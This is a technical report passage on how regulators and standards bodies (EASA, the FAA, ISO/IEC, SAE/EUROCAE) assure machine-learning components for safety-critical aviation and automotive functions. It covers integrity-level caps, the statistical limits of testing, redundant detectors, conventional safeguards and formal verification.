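In Issue 02, EASA warns that current machine-learning technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives. Mathematical proofs of robustness seem limited to small regions around particular inputs. Existing hardware guidance does not cover graphics processors, on which many networks run. EASA also accepts that the W-shaped process may not make a neural network's inner workings transparent enough. If a developer can only partly meet the learning objectives, EASA suggests a monitor that can switch to a conventional backup. Partly because of these gaps, EASA has kept the most critical functions out of its initial scope.

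Most objectives come with what EASA calls "anticipated" means of compliance, but many of these list options without specifying how much is enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise says that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use, and that developers get little help in deriving a network's operational design domain from the conditions the whole system will meet. The second gap is serious because the data requirements, the tests and the bound all depend on that domain.

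An industry standard was supposed to fill in much of this detail. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee that described the shortcomings of existing standards in 2021 went on to draft it, as ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In March 2024 EASA said the standard was still under way and expected to refine its own data requirements as the standard progressed. When EASA (2026) summarised its AI work for Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026, it did not mention the standard. This is only weak evidence of delay, since the summary listed EASA's own documents.

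EASA has started to write rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which requires aviation rules to take account of its provisions for high-risk systems. The proposal applies first to the aviation domains named in the Act, and EASA wants to be able to extend the framework to others later. EASA still described it as a proposal in September 2026, so following it gave applicants no presumption of compliance.

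EASA (2026) has also proposed expanding the concept paper. It released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August, and its publication page still labels the document as proposed. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge; and Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the issue's opening chapters, reports that EASA now calls the operational domain a "proxy" for traceability. The term accurately describes the domain's role in Issue 02, where a developer who cannot link an output to a rule can at least show that it arose under declared conditions.

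### A map for other industries

The first broad document outside aviation was TR 5469, which ISO/IEC published in January 2024 as *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It builds on IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, and one annex covers how the software part of that standard applies to AI. Although a technical report sets no requirements, India adopted the identical text as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

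The report covers three uses of AI. A safety function may contain AI, such as a network that decides whether to brake. A conventional safety function may guard equipment that AI controls, as when a fixed limiter caps the speed of a robot with a learned controller. Engineers may also use AI to design a safety function, as in the example AVSI described, where machine learning tuned a flight controller's settings.

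TR 5469 then sorts each case in two ways. Usage levels describe how much influence the AI has over safety. The examples here extend the pedestrian-braking case:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, able to make decisions automatically | A network detects a pedestrian and the car brakes |
| A2 | Part of the system, but without automatic decisions | A network reports that the camera needs cleaning |
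| B1, B2 | Used only during development; the two levels again differ in whether automatic decisions are possible | A tool helps to design the braking function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned route planner picks busier streets, so emergency braking is needed more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A voice assistant plays music |

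The technology class depends on how well engineers can assure the AI. In Class I, they can develop and review it under existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and find further methods to establish them. In Class III, no adequate set of methods is known.

The pedestrian detector is at level A1 because the car brakes automatically on its output. It does not fit Class I, since nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like. Whether it belongs in Class II or Class III depends on whether methods such as those in EASA's guidance are good enough for the risk, and developers and assessors already disagree about that. The scheme is more useful for easier cases. The introduction to TR 5469 notes that a model can be transparent and complete enough to satisfy the usual requirements where a known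 scientific relationship connects its inputs to its outputs.

For AI that existing standards do not cover directly, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from the data and from human knowledge, and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers decide which properties matter, choose methods to achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the result. This approach resembles the W-shaped process but is less detailed. TR 5469 also lists the lack of a prior specification as a verification problem and warns that learning in service undermines verification.

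ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, to turn this advice into requirements.

### The specification for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, followed in December 2024. It covers AI in production vehicles and deals with three causes of dangerous behaviour, which the pedestrian detector can illustrate:

- An output insufficiency is a result that is not good enough even though nothing has broken. The network fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair because it saw too few in training.
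- A systematic error is a mistake in development. A programmer swaps the red and blue channels when preparing images for the network.
- A random hardware error is a physical fault. A memory cell flips and changes one of the weights.

ISO 26262 already covered systematic and hardware errors, and ISO 21448 covered insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI components without replacing either. It also settles whether a wrong classification could count as a hardware failure, a question Swedish engineers raised in workshops before 2017. A missed pedestrian is normally an output insufficiency, so a company cannot simply assign it a failure rate as it would for a worn part.

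The specification sets out a safety lifecycle for AI. Engineers start with the safety requirements assigned to the AI system in the vehicle's design and refine them into requirements they can check, such as a maximum miss rate under stated conditions. They then select a type of model and an architecture, manage the data through its own lifecycle, train the model, test it and analyse how it could fail. After release they monitor vehicles on the road and may revise the requirements or the data based on what they find.

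An assurance argument combines the results into a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable, in which each claim rests on evidence or a stated assumption. For the pedestrian detector, one claim might be that the network misses few enough pedestrians in daylight. The evidence would include test results, and a supporting claim would be that the test images represent the roads where the car will drive. Setting out the case this way lets a reviewer challenge any step and makes weak assumptions easier to find, although a well-organised case can still rest on poor data.

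ISO/PAS 8800 comes close to the requirements that Salay and Czarnecki drafted in 2018. Unlike ISO 26262, it does not grade its methods by ASIL, so it has no table showing how strongly it recommends a method of training or testing a network at each level. A team working on an ASIL D function still takes the grade from ISO 26262, but must make its own case for how much data and testing that grade requires.

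## Which integrity levels are open, and who says the highest are not

In aviation, developers of machine-learning functions have a workable route to approval at level D and a draft one at level C. EASA and the committee writing the new industry standard have closed levels A and B for now. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no such cutoff for cars.

### How level D opened

Dmitriev and colleagues argued in 2022 that a learned function can meet every DO-178C objective that applies at level D. In their approach, developers write ordinary text requirements for the function and train the network as part of system design. They then give the trained network to the software team as a set of low-level requirements, and the team writes code for its arithmetic. Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, but the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at level D.

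They rejected the more obvious approach of treating a file of weights as a parameter file under DO-178C. The standard has rules for parameter files, such as configuration tables, which change what a program does without changing its code. The developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which they considered impossible for a large network.

Level C, unlike level D, includes objectives for low-level requirements. Reviewers would have to check that the network is accurate and consistent as a statement of requirements, and testers would have to show that they had covered those requirements. The level D argument is a sound reading of the standard, but it works because DO-178C requires so little at that level. Passengers are protected mainly because a failure would have only a minor effect.

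The group's later runway-sign study reached level C by running two level D networks side by side under a monitor. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) count it among the demonstrations that learned systems can fit conventional assurance up to level C, but they consider the standard methods insufficient above that level.

The FAA has agreed with one company on how to certify a neural network. Collins Aerospace's cruise-level function suggests an altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to use it, so the function is only DAL D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, the company first sent the FAA a white paper on the network's design, operating conditions, training and test results. The two sides then recorded a means of compliance in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle certification questions specific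 to a project. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that this took more than a year of work with the FAA. The function was not a new capability, Ford said, and "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

The agreement sets a precedent, but for an easy case. The network replaces an existing algorithm, and a poor suggestion is more likely to waste fuel than to endanger anyone.

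Bezzecchi and colleagues expected Europe's first approvals by the end of 2025, through special conditions and similar agreements for individual projects. EASA's September 2026 summary for Asia-Pacific regulators listed guidance, research and a rule proposal but no approved product. The summary was not a register of approvals, so there may have been approvals it did not include.

### EASA's cap

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA sets the limit by item. An item is a single piece of hardware or software, and its level is called its IDAL. The limit covers every item in an AI/ML constituent, EASA's term for the trained model plus the hardware and software that prepare its inputs and process its outputs.

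- For supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer, EASA will initially accept only constituents with no items at IDAL A or B, SWAL 1 or 2, or AL 1, 2 or 3.
- For unsupervised learning, where the examples carry no answers, it will initially accept only items at IDAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5.
- Developers should not reduce the assurance level of any item inside a constituent.

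SWAL (software assurance level) and AL (assurance level) come from different industry standards and grade the ground systems that manage air traffic and help aircraft navigate. SWAL runs from 1 to 4 and AL from 1 to 6, with 1 the strictest on both scales.

The draft industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is limited to supervised learning, up to DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft.

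| Strictest level open | Aircraft | SWAL | AL |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02, supervised learning | C | 3 | 4 |
| EASA Issue 02, unsupervised learning | D | 4 | 5 |
| Draft ARP6983/ED-324, supervised learning | C | 2 | 3 |

The two caps are the same for aircraft but differ for air traffic. If neither changes, a supplier could follow the finished standard for an AL 3 system and still have a system that EASA does not accept.

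EASA says it set its cap because it has little operational experience with its guidance and cannot yet offer a means of compliance for some demanding objectives at the highest levels. It adds that methods for unsupervised learning, such as generalisation bounds, are even less mature.

The ban on reductions undercuts the Munich group's route to level C, because if it applies to both runway-sign networks, each would have to meet level C by itself. The FAA was similarly strict with Collins and did not relax the requirements for the company's network, even though it was only one part of a larger system.

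It is unclear whether EASA's current proposals will keep the cap. Neither EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 nor its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions it. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 would let an AI system that makes operations safer overall drop one assurance level, if an EASA board agrees. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a set floor. If that account is right, EASA may loosen its ban on reductions but keep limits at the highest levels.

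### "Not yet" in the United States and on the standards committee

The FAA sets no fixed cutoff for criticality. Its 2024 roadmap lists "Take an Incremental Approach" among its principles, and its slides from the same year describe gaining experience at low criticality before moving to high. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as places to gain that experience.

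The committee behind ARP6983/ED-324 includes regulators and has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. In its slides, it describes the cap at level C as a guard against "novelty uncertainties". A developer must still do the usual hazard assessment, and cannot use the standard if the result is above level C. The committee plans a second issue that covers more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

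Even the first issue is late. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the finished model. It wants evidence about the model, such as its expected error and how much a small change in the input changes the output.

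### How far testing can go

Experience in service can prove only a limited amount, for reasons given in two 1993 papers, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

The 3/T rule for failure-free hours comes from a short calculation. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5%, for 95% confidence, gives

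T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

The table applies this to the failure rates that the FAA associates with each class of failure.

| Failure class (level) | Allowed rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (D) | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major (C) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous (B) | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic (A) | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

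A single failure during the test raises the required test hours from about 3/λ to 4.7/λ. Any change to the software also weakens the case for counting the hours flown before the change.

A hundred aircraft could fly the test hours for level C in about four months, but would need 34 years for level B. EASA's cap therefore falls roughly where testing stops being practical, although EASA does not give this as its reason. The comparison is loose because the failure rates behind it apply to whole systems, and regulators do not assign a failure rate to software.

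Littlewood and Strigini also point out that if a program has run for T hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another T hours without failing is only about one half. A thousand hours without failure are therefore weak evidence that the program will run for a million more.

Conventional level A software could not pass such a test either, and regulators accept it on the basis of development assurance. Littlewood and Strigini argued that combining evidence from development assurance with testing raises the level of reliability that engineers can justify, but not enough for the most critical systems. Anyone who uses the 1993 argument to exclude neural networks from level A therefore has to explain why conventional software belongs there.

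Reviewers cannot read a network's weights as they read code, so the process evidence is weaker. A trained network also usually has a known error rate, while a conventional program ideally enters service with no known dangerous faults. Suppose a camera takes ten images per second and its detector misses a pedestrian in one image out of a thousand. With someone constantly in view, that is 36 misses per hour. Combining several images helps if the misses are scattered, but successive images look alike, so misses tend to come in runs. The developer therefore has to show that the rest of the system makes these errors harmless, rather than that there are no errors.

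### Two detectors

One obvious remedy is a second detector. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same one only once in a million. But if a fraction s of each detector's misses are shared, then for a miss rate of p the chance that both fail is about

s·p + ((1 − s)·p)²

With p = 0.001 and s = 0.1, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. Sharing a tenth of their misses makes the two detectors about a hundred times more likely to both miss than if their misses were independent. A third detector with the same weakness would not reduce the first term.

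To get close to one miss in a million, the detectors would have to share no more than about one in 1,000 of their misses. Showing that at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 misses by one detector, none of them shared by the other, and therefore about three million independent images of pedestrians. That is expensive but possible, whereas the rates required for level A are too low to demonstrate this way. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to running separately written programs side by side, arguing that nobody can show by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

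A 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson also gives direct evidence against assuming independence. They ran a million tests on 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification, and the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Neural networks have further reasons to fail together, such as shared training images, shared labelling mistakes and glare from a low sun. Different designs and training data help, as in the runway-sign study, but a different kind of sensor probably helps more, because glare that blinds a camera does not affect radar.

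The rule for combining the detectors matters too. If the car brakes when either one reports a pedestrian, it misses fewer people but brakes unnecessarily up to twice as often, and unnecessary braking can carry the stricter ASIL. If it brakes only when both agree, it brakes unnecessarily less often but misses more people. The runway-sign monitor blocks the output when the networks disagree, which suits an alert that can safely stay silent. An aircraft taxiing itself would also need a safe action to take when the output is blocked.

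### Only with a conventional safeguard

Several engineers would accept a learned component in a critical function if conventional software limits the harm it can do. At the panel Evans covered, Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, an air-taxi developer, said learned modules "must operate within guardrails". These are layers of hardware and software that detect a fault, alert the pilot and put the aircraft in a safe mode. Joby's autonomous flight system uses machine learning only for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) likewise points to safety monitors "developed using traditional techniques to bound the overall system behaviour".

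For cars, Salay and colleagues doubted that better training data alone would suffice at a high ASIL, so they wanted fault tolerance as well. Borg and colleagues planned a conventional fallback.

This works best when recognising a dangerous output is easier than producing a good one. A short conventional program can check that a learned autopilot never banks beyond 30 degrees, without being able to fly the approach itself. Developers can build that program to the highest integrity level, and the network then has to be good enough that the program rarely intervenes.

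A network's failure to detect a pedestrian is much harder to catch. Another component has to detect the person, and if a conventional program could do that reliably, there would be little need for the network. A radar system that brakes for any solid object can catch some of these misses, but it causes more false alarms. The fallback must also be safe, and an aircraft about to touch down can't simply stop as a taxiing one can.

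A safeguard would not be enough to make a network acceptable in a level A function under EASA's 2024 rules. EASA bans reducing the network's level below that of the function, so the network stays at level A, which EASA will not accept. Engineers who favour conventional monitors therefore need EASA to relax both this ban and its cap on the network's level.

### Not by any known method

Few of the documents that set or propose standards state that no known method could justify a learned function at the highest levels. The closest to a prohibition is in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which recommends against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. That entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system, and has little bearing on a frozen network that recognises pedestrians. TR 5469 has a class for AI that no known methods can assure, but leaves engineers to decide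 what belongs in it.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for some uses. It also rejects the idea that calling a system "AI" justifies less control or understanding of it.

Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, made the broadest claim, but it was about all complex software, not machine learning specifically. EASA has no accepted method for levels A and B today, and differs from them mainly in expecting that experience and research may provide one.

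### Why some researchers expect higher levels to open

Mathematical proof offers a way around the limits of testing because it can cover every input in a stated range, not just those tested. Katz and colleagues built a solver called Reluplex and used it to prove ten safety properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

Network size is one obstacle. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons because the underlying problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Particular networks may be easier than this worst case. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of tools for collision avoidance in which none was both complete and able to handle large networks.

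Their own work avoids the problem for one kind of function. ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, chooses its advice from a table computed in advance. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres exceeds 2 GB, while a recent flight-management computer has 512 MB of memory. Christensen and colleagues compressed the tables of two simplified, open-source versions in three steps:

1. They trained a small network to reproduce the table. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 neurons and got at least 97% of the entries right.
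2. They ran every entry through the network and stored the ones it got wrong in a correction table.
3. In operation, the computer checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

The combination gives the original answer at every point in the table. It needs almost a thousand times less space for the horizontal system and more than ten times less for the vertical one. With a less accurate network, the combination would be just as correct but would need a larger correction table.

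This is the best case for opening the higher integrity levels to machine learning, since a wrong instruction from such a system could steer two aircraft into each other. But checking every point in the table does not by itself prove what happens between the points. An earlier version of the method covered whole regions, but only for part of the problem. The full ACAS X systems also have up to 10,000 times as many states as the simplified ones.

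The method needs a table of correct answers, and none exists for camera images. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256^10,000 possible versions, and nobody has labelled them. Faster solvers would not remove this obstacle, because a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove.

Ford does not think the industry needs to reinvent assurance. He would verify each function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether engineers programmed it or trained it. That approach suits the cruise-level function well, but testing cannot establish a function's behaviour at level A, so the assurance case there would need another basis.

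Paul, Prince and colleagues propose a safety argument for a system at the highest level in a report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System using Overarching Properties*. Overarching properties are an alternative to DO-178C's long list of objectives. The applicant argues that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system delivers it, and that anything else the system does is harmless. The report works through the possible failures of a neural-network system that lines an aircraft up with the runway, writes requirements to contain them, and sets out the evidence and assumptions that each step needs. It is only a proposal, and the FAA would still have to decide whether the evidence was strong enough for a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft.
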